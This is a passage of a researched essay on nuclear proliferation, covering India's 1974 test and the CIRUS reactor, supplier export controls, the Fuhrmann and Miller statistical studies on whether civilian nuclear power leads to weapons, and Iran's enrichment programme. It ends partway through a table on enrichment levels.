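In the spring of 1973, John Pinajian, an American scientist representing the US Atomic Energy Commission in India, could not get access to people and buildings at Trombay. He concluded that India "may well have decided" to test. The secretary of state saw the report and asked for more. The investigators thought the analysts should also have taken it into account.

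These lapses are easy to overstate. The investigators thought that the August 1972 estimate should have put the odds of a decision to test at 60 to 40 instead of even, but the revised odds would hardly have served as a warning. India had also kept its secret well. The design team had about 75 people, and Ramanna later explained that the planners avoided writing down their decisions.

It is also unclear what the US government would have done with a warning. Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, ordered a study of a possible Indian test in July 1972. It reached him after 1 September and went no further. Its drafters feared that visible American pressure would speed up a test. The strongest form of pressure that State Department lawyers could find was to stop supplying enriched uranium to Tarapur, an American-built power station north of Bombay. They noted that India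 might respond by refusing to pay the 88 million dollars it owed for the plant and its fuel.

Later events suggest that detection can help stop a test when a government is looking and has some influence. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for another test, and pressure from Washington helped to stop it (Richelson, 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). Three years later India hid its work more carefully and surprised the Americans again.

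### Who paid for the test

Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India at once. Its engineers stopped work on the second reactor of a power station they were helping to build in Rajasthan. According to CCNR (1996), a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, the loss of Canadian support delayed the reactor's start-up until 1981. The Soviet Union replaced some of the fuel and equipment. In *Slow Release*, the historian Robert Anderson describes finding in the archives that Canada began negotiating with India in early 1975 to resume cooperation, without telling its allies, and that only a split in the Canadian cabinet ended the talks.

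Washington preferred to leave the matter to the Canadians. Kissinger, now secretary of state, told reporters that the material came "from a Canadian reactor that did not have appropriate safeguards" and didn't mention the American heavy water (quoted in Artistes pour la Paix, *Canada’s plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*). Anderson reports that officials searched Washington for proof of the sale and eventually found it in a cupboard at their Delhi embassy. But they must have known something about it. On the day of the test, the embassy's deputy chief, Schneider, cabled that the United States had supplied heavy water for CIRUS on a promise of peaceful use and had spelled out in 1970 what it took the promise to mean (*Indian Nuclear Explosion*, 1974). In August, a division of the Atomic Energy Commission argued in its *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) that there was a "compelling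 political need" to take this up with India, but advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur.

India and the United States disagreed about whether the test broke India's promise. Schneider noted that the Indians "do not agree with our interpretation", but found nothing deceptive in their public statements, since they had said all along that they were studying peaceful explosions. The American interpretation makes more sense physically, because a device powerful enough to dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon. But the promise was too vague to enforce, because the contract did not explicitly rule out explosives and a warning sent 14 years later could not change its terms. India had also made its own reading clear before the test, and the United States had gone on helping it.

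Supplier countries began to close that gap. In late 1974 Kissinger started secret talks that led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose first seven members, including France, the Soviet Union and Canada, met in London the following year. Their guidelines, published in 1978, list the goods that should be exported only under safeguards. Buyers must promise not to use these goods for any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose, and sellers should show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

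The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by making American nuclear exports to countries without recognised nuclear weapons conditional on "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities and not only the imported items. Under this rule, a country could not run one inspected reactor with American help and an uninspected one next door. Paul Leventhal, who was on the US Senate staff in 1974, says that the Atomic Energy Commission telephoned him the day after the test to assure him that the United States had nothing to do with it, and that it took him two years to establish that this was false. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, argued that there would have been no Act without CIRUS and the discovery of the hidden heavy water. As a participant, he may overrate the importance of his own discovery,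 but the full-scope rule closely fits the Indian case.

These penalties fell mostly on the wrong plants. Canada's withdrawal delayed a power station, and the Act disrupted fuel for Tarapur, which was already under inspection. The Indian magazine Frontline's *Kissinger and Indias Bomb* (2009) accuses Washington of breaking a promise to supply fuel regularly. CIRUS needed little from abroad by then, and it kept making plutonium until 2010. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their 1992 full-scope rule in return for inspections at the plants India listed as civilian.

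### What the test counts against

India took the plutonium for its bomb from CIRUS, a reactor that never generated electricity and that nobody had the right to inspect. By May 1974 India also had power reactors at Tarapur and in Rajasthan, both under inspection, but it did not need either for the bomb. American officials had expected this. According to the legal paper that Sisco circulated in 1972, if India exploded a device with plutonium from an American-assisted reactor, the plutonium would probably come from CIRUS, because the others were under inspection. So far the case supports people who defend power stations, and it supports safeguards even more.

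One piece of evidence points the other way. Canadian inspectors who had repeatedly visited the Rajasthan station told the American embassy privately that it had contributed some weapons-grade plutonium to India's stock, though perhaps not to the device itself. They knew of "several" fuel bundles that had come out after producing less than 600 megawatt-days per tonne, perhaps a tenth of what an electricity company would want. Operators also remove fuel early when it is faulty or when a reactor is new, so a few bundles prove little. The inspectors' wider worry is more convincing. Refuelling a Canadian power reactor while it runs makes it hard to confirm how long each bundle has stayed inside, and some of their colleagues feared that the design would become known as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit".

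The stronger argument against the power programme concerns the reprocessing plant at Trombay. India has little uranium and a great deal of thorium, so Bhabha planned to build power reactors in stages. The first would make plutonium to fuel a second kind of reactor, which would help turn thorium into fuel. The plan required reprocessing, which gave India a respectable reason to build the plant. Yet the plant opened in 1964, five years before India's first power station and decades before any power station would run on plutonium. It may have been a sincere first step in a long programme, but in its early years its only substantial source of used fuel was CIRUS, and the plutonium it recovered was good material for bombs.

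The same people ran India's nuclear power and explosives work. Bhabha headed both the Atomic Energy Commission and the government department behind the power programme, and the Trombay research centre that served the reactors later designed the explosive. When a member of India's constituent assembly asked in 1948 why peaceful research needed secrecy, Nehru replied that he did not know "how to distinguish between the two", meaning peaceful and military work. Sarkar (2022) argues in *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the programme, that its leaders deliberately kept the purpose of their technology ambiguous, which helped them deflect both foreign controls and criticism at home. Bhabha's campaign for an explosion is a clear example of the lobbying that Miller lists among the suspected links.

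The State Department's 1972 *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156* estimated that India could test a bomb at short notice and run a rudimentary weapons programme for $10 million to $20 million a year. Missiles able to reach the big Chinese cities would cost $2 billion to $2.75 billion. The bomb was the cheap part because India already had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the workforce, all developed for other stated reasons. Holdren worried about this situation, in which a government is so close to a bomb that it needs only a modest reason to build one. The Americans thought at the time that India's strongest motive might be status.

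### Whether India could have done it alone

India probably could have built a bomb without foreign civilian help, but much later. The Canadians believed in 1960 that India might complete CIRUS without them, though by then India had their design and most of the equipment. Indian engineers built the reprocessing plant using methods that the United States had published under Atoms for Peace. A heavy-water plant at Nangal, which India bought from a German company, began production in 1962 and could in principle have replaced the American supply within a couple of years.

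Dhruva, the larger plutonium-making reactor that India built at Trombay after CIRUS, is the best indication of what India could do by itself. Work on it was under way in the 1970s, and it did not reach full power until 1988. CIRUS took about four years from the signing of the agreement to its first chain reaction, and another three to reach full power. The comparison exaggerates the value of Canada's help because Dhruva was more than twice as powerful and India built it while suppliers were refusing to sell to it. But it also understates that value, because Dhruva's builders had learned their trade on CIRUS and many Indian physicists and engineers had trained at Canada's Chalk River laboratory. It seems reasonable to guess that Canada's help saved India five to ten years.

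Foreign help also mattered politically. Nehru called the bomb a "symbol of evil" and would hardly have paid for a plutonium reactor in 1956 to start a weapons programme, but he could accept one as a research project that Canada was largely paying for. China's test in 1964 did most to make Indians want a bomb, and by then CIRUS was already running at full power and the reprocessing plant had been open for six months. India's pursuit of a bomb came before its first power station if researchers date it from 1964, but after if they date it from the preparations of 1972.

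India waited almost ten years after China's test to explode one device, and according to the National Security Archive it made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had ordered a weapons programme in early 1972, before India's test, and by the mid-1970s American intelligence was reporting that the programme was active.

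## Whether countries with reactors have been more likely to seek the bomb

India used a research reactor to produce the plutonium for its first bomb, but Denmark, Peru, Portugal and Jamaica also acquired research reactors and never tried to build a bomb. To see whether India was typical, two political scientists compared many countries over many years, and their findings seem to conflict. Matthew Fuhrmann found that receiving civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, while Nicholas Miller found no clear evidence that having nuclear power stations does.

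### Civilian help of every kind

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced threats to their security.

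Statisticians call this last result an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A reactor and trained physicists make little difference to a government with no enemies. If a neighbour turns hostile, they make a bomb feasible, which is the temptation in Fuhrmann's title. Holdren had feared much the same thing. Fuhrmann's two case studies are India and Pakistan. India fits the pattern well, since Canada promised the reactor in 1956 and China tested its bomb in 1964.

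Surprisingly, many kinds of help seem to raise the risk of proliferation, even training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. If he is right, suppliers cannot make nuclear trade safe just by refusing to sell the most dangerous items.

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded the next year, in an exchange with Fuhrmann published as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig had already offered a rival account in *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), which concerns "sensitive" assistance, a category covering enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) later compared Kroenig's view that the risk comes from sensitive transfers with Fuhrmann's view that it comes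 from peaceful nuclear agreements in general.

The difference matters for policy because, on Kroenig's account, a supplier could sell reactors fairly safely and refuse to sell the rest. India counts against that, since it imported a reactor and then built its own reprocessing plant from published methods. Pakistan fits Kroenig's account better, since China gave it enrichment or reprocessing technology and, in the early 1980s, enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs.

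Any link between civilian nuclear agreements and weapons is hard to interpret, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to sign such agreements. Some of the help they provide may therefore result from interest in weapons rather than cause it.

### Power stations alone

Miller asked a narrower question, counting a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor running or under construction. To identify countries that sought weapons, he used a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, who dates a country's pursuit of a bomb from a serious step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on equipment useful only for weapons.

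On this list, seventeen countries sought a bomb between 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, and 2009. Ten of them had an energy programme at some point during the attempt, but only five started the energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Miller doubts that Iran should be counted, because it had suspended work on its reactor before it began seeking weapons. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

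That count of one could easily have been higher. Pakistan missed being included by eleven months, and India would have been counted alongside Argentina if Way had dated its pursuit from the preparations of 1972.

Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never sought a bomb. That count slightly overstates the case for nuclear power, since seven inherited their reactors when a larger country broke up and four never finished building one. Still, the list includes countries with frightening neighbours, such as Finland, Japan and West Germany.

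Miller compared how often weapons programmes began from 1954 to 2000, counting in country-years (one country in one year). He published percentages, and multiplying each by the number of country-years it covers gives the number of programmes that began. The last column shows the chance of at least one start in thirty years, which is 1 − (1 − r)^30, where r is the yearly chance.

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly chance | Chance over 30 years |
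| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25 per cent | 7 per cent |
| At least one running | 592 | 1 | 0.17 per cent | 5 per cent |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20 per cent | 6 per cent |
| At least one running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51 per cent | 14 per cent |

The first two rows suggest that power reactors make a weapons programme slightly less likely, and the last two that they more than double the chance. Both comparisons use the same fifteen starts. The 0.17 per cent comes from one country, and the 0.51 per cent from four. One of the five countries named above drops out, probably because Miller matched each year's reactors with what the country did a year later. If the fifteen starts had fallen at random, about two would have been in the 780 country-years with an energy programme, so the gap between 14 and 6 per cent comes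 from about two extra countries. Miller gives the gap a p-value of 0.10, so chance alone would produce one this large about one time in ten.

Subtracting the table's second row from its fourth leaves 188 country-years in which a country was building a power reactor but had none running. Three weapons programmes began in those years, or 1.6 per cent a year, about nine times the rate in countries with a working reactor. Three is a very small number, but the pattern counts against the theory that power stations lead governments to seek bombs by giving them plutonium, because an unfinished reactor has made none. It fits better with Shellenberger's later view that governments interested in bombs also want power stations. Training and foreign contacts do begin before a reactor runs, so civilian programmes could still have had some influence on decisions to seek the bomb. The 14 per cent figure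 also depends on the risk staying level for thirty years, while these figures suggest that it is concentrated in the first few.

Countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrial than others, which could also help them build bombs. Miller therefore ran nine logistic regressions, which estimate how one factor changes the odds of an event while holding others fixed. He measured energy programmes in three ways: whether a country had a reactor running or under construction, whether it had one running, and how many it had running. He tested each measure with an adjustment for time alone, then with controls for wealth and industry, and then with controls for politics, including rivalries, recent military disputes and nuclear-armed allies. He did not control for cooperation agreements or sensitive assistance, because a power programme might lead to weapons through these, and controlling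 for them could hide the effect he was looking for.

None of the nine results was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level, and in seven of them energy programmes were associated with fewer weapons programmes. Without controls for wealth, the result least favourable to nuclear power had a p-value of 0.09, which rose to 0.26 when Miller excluded Iran. With wealth and industry included, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb in a given year by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by seven. The 40 per cent increase would turn a 6 per cent chance over thirty years into about 8 per cent.

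Countries that sought the bomb were about as likely to get it with a nuclear energy programme as without one. Of the nine that had a programme when their attempt ended, four succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), or 44 per cent. Of the eight that had none, three succeeded (China, Israel and North Korea), or 37.5 per cent. There are too few countries to make the difference meaningful.

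North Korea could go in either group. Its plutonium came from a supposed power reactor, but it hid the construction for years, and satellite pictures from the early 2000s showed no power lines. If it counts as having an energy programme, the rates become 50 per cent for countries with such programmes and about 29 per cent for those without. Even that gap could easily be due to chance, and other researchers' lists of weapons programmes mostly show no advantage for countries with power stations.

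### What so few cases can show

Soon after the paper appeared, WISE International accused Miller of favouring the results he liked. It relied mainly on the gap between 0.51 and 0.20 per cent, which it wrongly called statistically significant (the p-value was 0.10), and Miller had reported both comparisons. But the group was right that some people misrepresented the paper. Ben Heard, an Australian advocate of nuclear power, had cited it as showing that embracing nuclear power makes a nation "empirically less likely" to start a weapons programme, although Miller found no significant difference in either direction.

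Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, so they could miss a real effect. By a rough calculation, a simple test would give a significant result only if at least five of the fifteen starts on seeking a bomb fell in country-years with an energy programme. If energy programmes doubled the yearly chance of seeking a bomb, the test would detect this less than a quarter of the time. He replies that low power would worry him more if his estimates were large and positive but uncertain, whereas most are small and negative. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that reactors routinely lead to bombs, but it does not rule out a doubling, which would matter for a risk this serious.

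WISE International's better objection is that Miller overlooks how a government can use a power programme as cover before it builds anything. Khidhir Hamza, who worked on Iraq's bomb, recalled that in 1973 Iraq decided to acquire a research reactor and reprocessing facilities while claiming to want the expertise for future power stations. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister around 1970, wanted a power reactor that would make electricity and, "if you decided later on", an atomic bomb. Miller lists both countries as having had no energy programme. WISE International counts both as having had one, which brings the total to twelve of the seventeen countries that sought the bomb.

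Hamza and Gorton are good evidence that governments saw power programmes as cover. The new count proves less, because if it includes planned reactors for countries that sought the bomb, it must include them for all other countries too. According to Miller, more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Most of them, including Chile, Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, never sought the bomb.

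### Why the two studies differ

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted nuclear cooperation agreements of all kinds, including those that led only to training or a research reactor. Miller counted power reactors whose construction had at least begun. CIRUS, which made the plutonium for India's bomb, was a research reactor, so it does not count as an energy programme in Miller's data.

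Miller defends this choice by arguing that the current debate is about power stations. Egypt, Algeria and Turkey already had research reactors and cooperation agreements, and people wanted to know whether power reactors would add to the danger. He also thinks that testing nuclear know-how in general would be nearly circular, since nobody can build a bomb without some.

In a 2012 book, Fuhrmann looked separately at agreements about nuclear power and found that they were also associated with a higher chance of seeking weapons. Miller answers that many of those countries never started building, which explains how both results can be true. If signing an agreement goes with a higher risk and building the power station does not, then either the agreement reflects an existing interest in weapons or something about a real power programme holds the government back from seeking them.

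### What a power programme exposes

Miller argues for the second possibility. He accepts that a power programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but he thinks it also makes it politically harder, for two reasons.

Nuclear power programmes attract attention. They buy from foreign companies, which gives spies a way to learn about them, and they have large buildings and known scientists to watch. Most also come with safeguards. Miller tested this with sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking bombs. Analysts underestimated progress in 14.8 per cent of the assessments of countries with power programmes and 51.5 per cent of the assessments of countries without them.

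Those percentages correspond to 4 assessments out of 27 and 17 out of 33, a large gap even in so small a sample. But American analysts were about as accurate for countries with an energy programme (10 assessments out of 27) as for other countries (11 out of 33). They overestimated the progress of the first group 48.1 per cent of the time, against 15.2 per cent for the second. Power reactors mainly seem to have made analysts more suspicious. Suspicion can still be useful, because a government that overestimates a threat is likely to act before it is too late, though it will also act against some countries that were further from a bomb than it thought.

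The assessments are also an uneven sample, because the US government chose which ones to release. When Miller counted only reactors already running, both kinds of error became less common, but the drop in underestimates was no longer statistically significant.

Iraq shows how looking for power reactors could mislead. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend "critically on the foreign supply of a nuclear reactor". But Iraq's secret enrichment work needed no reactor, and according to Miller the country was probably only a few years from a rudimentary bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

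Miller's second reason is that countries with power stations have more to lose. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, whose owners must either buy fuel abroad or enrich uranium themselves, which alarms other governments. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of the talks after India's test.

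The United States also sanctioned bomb-seekers more often if they had energy programmes. It had sanctions in force against them in 29 per cent of the country-years in which they were seeking a bomb, compared with 8.9 per cent for bomb-seekers without energy programmes. The difference remained after controls for whether the country was an American ally or adversary and for the tougher American laws that applied after 1976. Washington can easily withhold fuel from a country that buys it from the United States, and the figures don't measure whether sanctions worked. Miller writes that unilateral American sanctions have seldom made a country give up an existing weapons programme, and that their main value may be delay.

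### Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea

The best evidence that dependence restrains governments comes from countries that stopped seeking the bomb. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building one. The programme was meant mainly to produce electricity, with plutonium as a by-product, so critics of nuclear power would have been right about Sweden's intentions.

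The plan failed because its two purposes conflicted. By the early 1960s Sweden was using American heavy water, and military use of it would have violated the spirit of the country's agreement with Washington. Sweden also needed a reprocessing plant, but its power programme was too small to justify the expense before 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had calculated that light-water reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. But these reactors would produce worse plutonium for bombs, and their fuel would come from the United States, subject to inspections. Washington kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but by then a weapons programme would have damaged the power programme that was supposed to support it.

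Taiwan and South Korea both started weapons programmes first and power programmes shortly afterwards, in the 1970s. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands over its nuclear work, and most said that Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

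After the 1973 oil crisis, South Korea was trying to rely less on imported energy. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to block the sale of power reactors unless South Korea dropped its plan for a reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

Miller calls these easy cases for his theory, because all three countries were friendly with the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also depended on American protection and aid, which Washington also threatened to reduce, so nobody can say how much the fuel mattered by itself. Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance* gives some support. As van Hooft (2020) summarises it in a roundtable, Lanoszka thinks that American coercion of allies mattered less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence did more to stop a programme.

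Nuclear agencies do not always lobby for bombs. Bhabha did so in India, but Japan's nuclear industry had a large power programme to protect. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese weapon because they feared it would harm their reprocessing plans. Nuclear establishments apparently lobby for whatever keeps them in business, which in Japan meant keeping access to foreign uranium and the trust of other countries.

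### A self-defeating prophecy

Miller cautiously calls the belief that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons a self-defeating prophecy. Policymakers held this belief from the 1940s, so they created inspections, export rules and the threat of sanctions, which weakened the link. In the 1970s the United States fought plans to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In each case it blocked the sale, at least in part, or won stricter safeguards. The buyers had justified all these purchases as part of an energy programme.

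If Miller is right, the fear helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, so people who cite that number as proof that the fear was foolish are mistaken. This would also count against Lovins and colleagues, who held that no policy against the spread of weapons could coexist with a commitment to nuclear power.

A simpler explanation is that the fear was mistaken from the start and the controls did little. The way to tell the two apart is to look at countries that escaped the controls, where the link should be strong. The four that got the bomb while they had energy programmes fit this fairly well:

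- France built its early power reactors to a design that also suited weapons plutonium. It faced no American sanctions, because Washington hardened its policy only after China's test in 1964.
- South Africa used its power programme to justify the enrichment plant that made its bomb material. It did face sanctions, but they were partly about apartheid, and its leaders thought that giving up the bomb would not end them.
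- India and Pakistan both used power programmes to justify plants that made bomb material. The United States imposed sanctions on them in the late 1970s and then waived them when it had other priorities.

These four cases support Miller, but he is explaining them in hindsight, and four cases can fit many explanations. His statistics count only the start of a weapons programme and its success, so they miss cases like France, where a power reactor enlarged an existing arsenal.

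The most serious rival explanation is selection. The countries that built nuclear power stations may mostly have been ones that did not want a bomb or that outsiders could easily pressure. Miller answers that countries with energy programmes were less open to trade than others and less likely to receive American aid. However, they were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies, which would have given them less need for a bomb of their own. He controlled for alliances, but nobody can fully measure how much a government wants a weapon.

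Selection could also have worked in the other direction. If governments know that power programmes attract inspectors and spies, those set on a bomb will avoid civilian power and work in secret. Miller says they would probably be wise to do so. Gas centrifuges are easy to hide, and most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. If governments have avoided civilian power for this reason, the controls have moved some of the danger from civilian programmes to secret ones. The controls may still have reduced the total danger, since countries working in secret cannot get open foreign help. But comparing countries with and without power stations would make the controls look more effective than they are.

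Government officials, many of whom wanted to sell reactors, wrote the export rules and threatened sanctions to keep civilian nuclear programs from leading to weapons. Miller's evidence does not show whether public suspicion pushed them to act. India's nuclear test seems to have had much more effect on the rules than any protest did.

### Countries that stop just short

Counting bombs also misses countries that have only nuclear latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach's data show that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring a bomb, and Miller reports that 15 of them had energy programmes. This association between energy programmes and latency is much stronger than any in Miller's figures on weapons.

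He replies that a country without a bomb cannot start a nuclear war, even by accident. He adds that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden might well have gone further if other governments had not been watching and threatening. Both points are reasonable, but the delay they describe lasts only as long as the pressure does. WISE International points to Japan, which separates plutonium for its power programme and has met little American resistance. It also believes American allies learned from the 2008 nuclear deal, which ended India's isolation, that the penalties for building a bomb would be manageable and short.

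Latency may itself benefit a country. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways an unarmed country can use it to discourage an attack. The country can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to retaliate once it has one, or leave enemies unsure of what it already has. The chapter also stresses the obstacles, and concludes that latency deters more than its critics allow but less than a bomb would. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how other governments respond to latency, argues that uncertainty about a latent country's intentions may lead the United States to seek its cooperation. If latency brings these benefits, a government has reasons to want enrichment or reprocessing even when it has no plan to build a weapon.

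Taiwan later accepted an agreement with the United States under which it gave up making nuclear fuel, as Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. South Korea, by then an exporter of reactors, instead argued that such an advanced country should be allowed to enrich and reprocess American-supplied material. It made this case during talks on renewing its own agreement, then due to expire in March 2014, according to NTI, an American research group. South Korea was using its nuclear industry, which had made it vulnerable in the 1970s, as grounds to ask for technology that the United States and Canada had denied it.

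### Whether the restraints will last

The restraints Miller describes depend on suppliers that are willing to use them, and the United States sells far fewer reactors than it once did. Of the 60 reactors under construction in 2017, American companies had sold only four abroad. Russia now leads the export market. It has long supplied fuel for the reactors it exports and taken the used fuel back, which reduces a customer's need to enrich or reprocess. But Miller worries that Russia may become less strict as its relations with the United States worsen. He warned in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), that the obstacles to proliferation came largely from effective policy and would need continued effort.

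Fuhrmann seems to agree that that policy is important. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he said that Miller's later book gives a richer understanding of how sanctions work against the spread of weapons.

Researchers disagree about the future risk of proliferation. At a climate conference in 2023, 22 countries adopted the aim of tripling nuclear energy capacity by 2050. In *National Security Risks Grow with New Nuclear Energy* (George Washington University, 2024), Sharon Squassoni expects the risks of proliferation, terrorism and sabotage to grow as countries pursue this goal, and thinks that small reactors designed for developing countries will add to those risks. She asks the United States to convene an international study of those designs. Miller (2024) thinks that the danger may be growing for other reasons, including the war in Ukraine,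 which suggested to some governments that only a bomb guarantees their safety. He thinks the outlook is less dire than it seems, partly because several of these pressures are old.

South Korea will be an important test of whether countries with reactors are more likely to seek the bomb. Ethik und Militär's *Non-Proliferation in an “Age of Nuclear Weapons”* lists it with Poland, Germany, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia among the countries without nuclear weapons that are now showing interest in nuclear deterrence. South Korea now has a large nuclear power industry that it could lose by seeking weapons, which it did not have in the 1970s, but it also has far more of the skill that a weapons programme would need.

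## Uranium enrichment in Iran and Saudi Arabia

A country that enriches its own uranium depends less on foreign suppliers, but its enrichment plant could also make bomb material. Most of the danger from nuclear power comes from this one step in making the fuel, so it may be a mistake to suspect nuclear power as a whole. Iran has a nuclear power station that few governments still object to, and enrichment plants that Israel and the United States have bombed. Saudi Arabia has no nuclear power stations or enrichment plants, but in July 2026 it signed an agreement with the United States that could eventually bring it both.

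### American help before 1979

Iran's nuclear programme began with American help, so AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* starts with Atoms for Peace. The two countries signed a cooperation agreement in 1957, and the United States supplied a small research reactor in Tehran that started up in 1967 on weapons-grade uranium. In 1974 the Shah, an oil-rich American ally, announced a plan for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, or about twenty large reactors. A West German company began building the first two at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, in 1975. Iran also bought an indirect share of about 10 per cent in Eurodif, a consortium that enriched uranium in France.

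American companies wanted some of this business, but the Ford and Carter administrations worried about plutonium and wanted a say in whether Iran could reprocess American fuel. The Shah's negotiators objected to restrictions that other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not face. The two sides had nearly settled the matter when the 1979 revolution ended the talks. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Islamic Republic still argues that it should not face stricter rules than other countries without the bomb.

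After the revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran reactor, and Iran never received enriched uranium from Eurodif. Iranian officials have cited both as reasons not to depend on foreign suppliers. The grievance is real, though it is also convenient for a government that wants its own enrichment plants. The threat of losing foreign fuel helped restrain Taiwan and South Korea, but Iran actually lost its fuel, which gave it an argument for making its own.

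### The plants revealed in 2002

Iran began working secretly on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iraq. It got its first designs from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. In the 1970s Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He took the designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make bomb material, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The technology therefore came originally from the civilian nuclear industry, although none of these buyers needed a power station to use it.

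In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Under the rules that then applied to Iran, it did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could legally build most of Natanz in secret. But Iran had broken other rules by failing to declare uranium it imported from China in 1991 and by testing centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

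The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to designing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. Iran has always said its enrichment is for peaceful purposes, mainly reactor fuel.

The plan for Natanz did not match that purpose very well. Iran intended to install about 50,000 simple centrifuges, each capable of roughly 0.9 separative work units a year, for a total of 45,000. That is less than half the roughly 105,000 that one large power reactor needs each year, but a bomb takes only about 4,800, so it is enough for nine bombs a year. A plant too small to be much use to an electricity company can still be large enough to supply an arsenal, so its small size should not reassure inspectors.

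### The power station at Bushehr

The German company left Bushehr in 1979 with one reactor mostly built, and Iraqi aircraft bombed the site several times in the 1980s. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish the reactor. The United States opposed the sale for years because it feared that Iranian engineers would learn skills useful for weapons and that the project would hide purchases for a secret programme.

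A fuel contract signed in 2005 did much to settle the dispute. Russia would supply the enriched fuel, and Iran would send the used fuel back after it had cooled. President George W. Bush came to support the arrangement and argued in 2007 that Iran did not need to learn to enrich uranium if Russia was supplying the fuel. The reactor joined the electricity grid in 2011.

Bushehr poses some weapons risk. A light-water reactor of its size makes roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year, about twenty times the annual output of India's CIRUS reactor. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which Iran has to keep until it is cool enough to ship. But the plutonium is reactor-grade, Iran has no known reprocessing plant to extract it, and inspectors can count the fuel assemblies one by one. Iran's centrifuges offered an easier route to a bomb than Bushehr, where it would have to take used fuel in view of inspectors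 and Russian staff, build a reprocessing plant and lose its fuel supply.

Iran's enrichment program also had very little to do with Bushehr, the country's only working power reactor, which already had a fuel supplier. Iran did plan to build more reactors, and it could argue with some justification that a Russian government might one day behave as the French and American ones had. Bushehr provided part of the excuse for enriching uranium but no technical help.

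### From reactor fuel to 60 per cent

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in an agreement with the United States and five other powers. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep only a small stock. It would use only about 5,000 of its simple centrifuges, which could enrich roughly enough uranium for one bomb in a year. It also gave inspectors far more access than before. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. Iran began breaking the limits the following year, and in April 2021, after sabotage at Natanz, it started enriching to 60 per cent.

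A limit on the enrichment percentage leaves a smaller safety margin than it appears to, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done at low percentages. The table extends the earlier calculation for reactor fuel. In the last step, the leftover uranium has the same concentration of uranium-235 as natural uranium.

| Level of enrichment | Where it comes up | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
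| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.67 per cent | Iran's limit under the 2015 agreement | 73 per cent |
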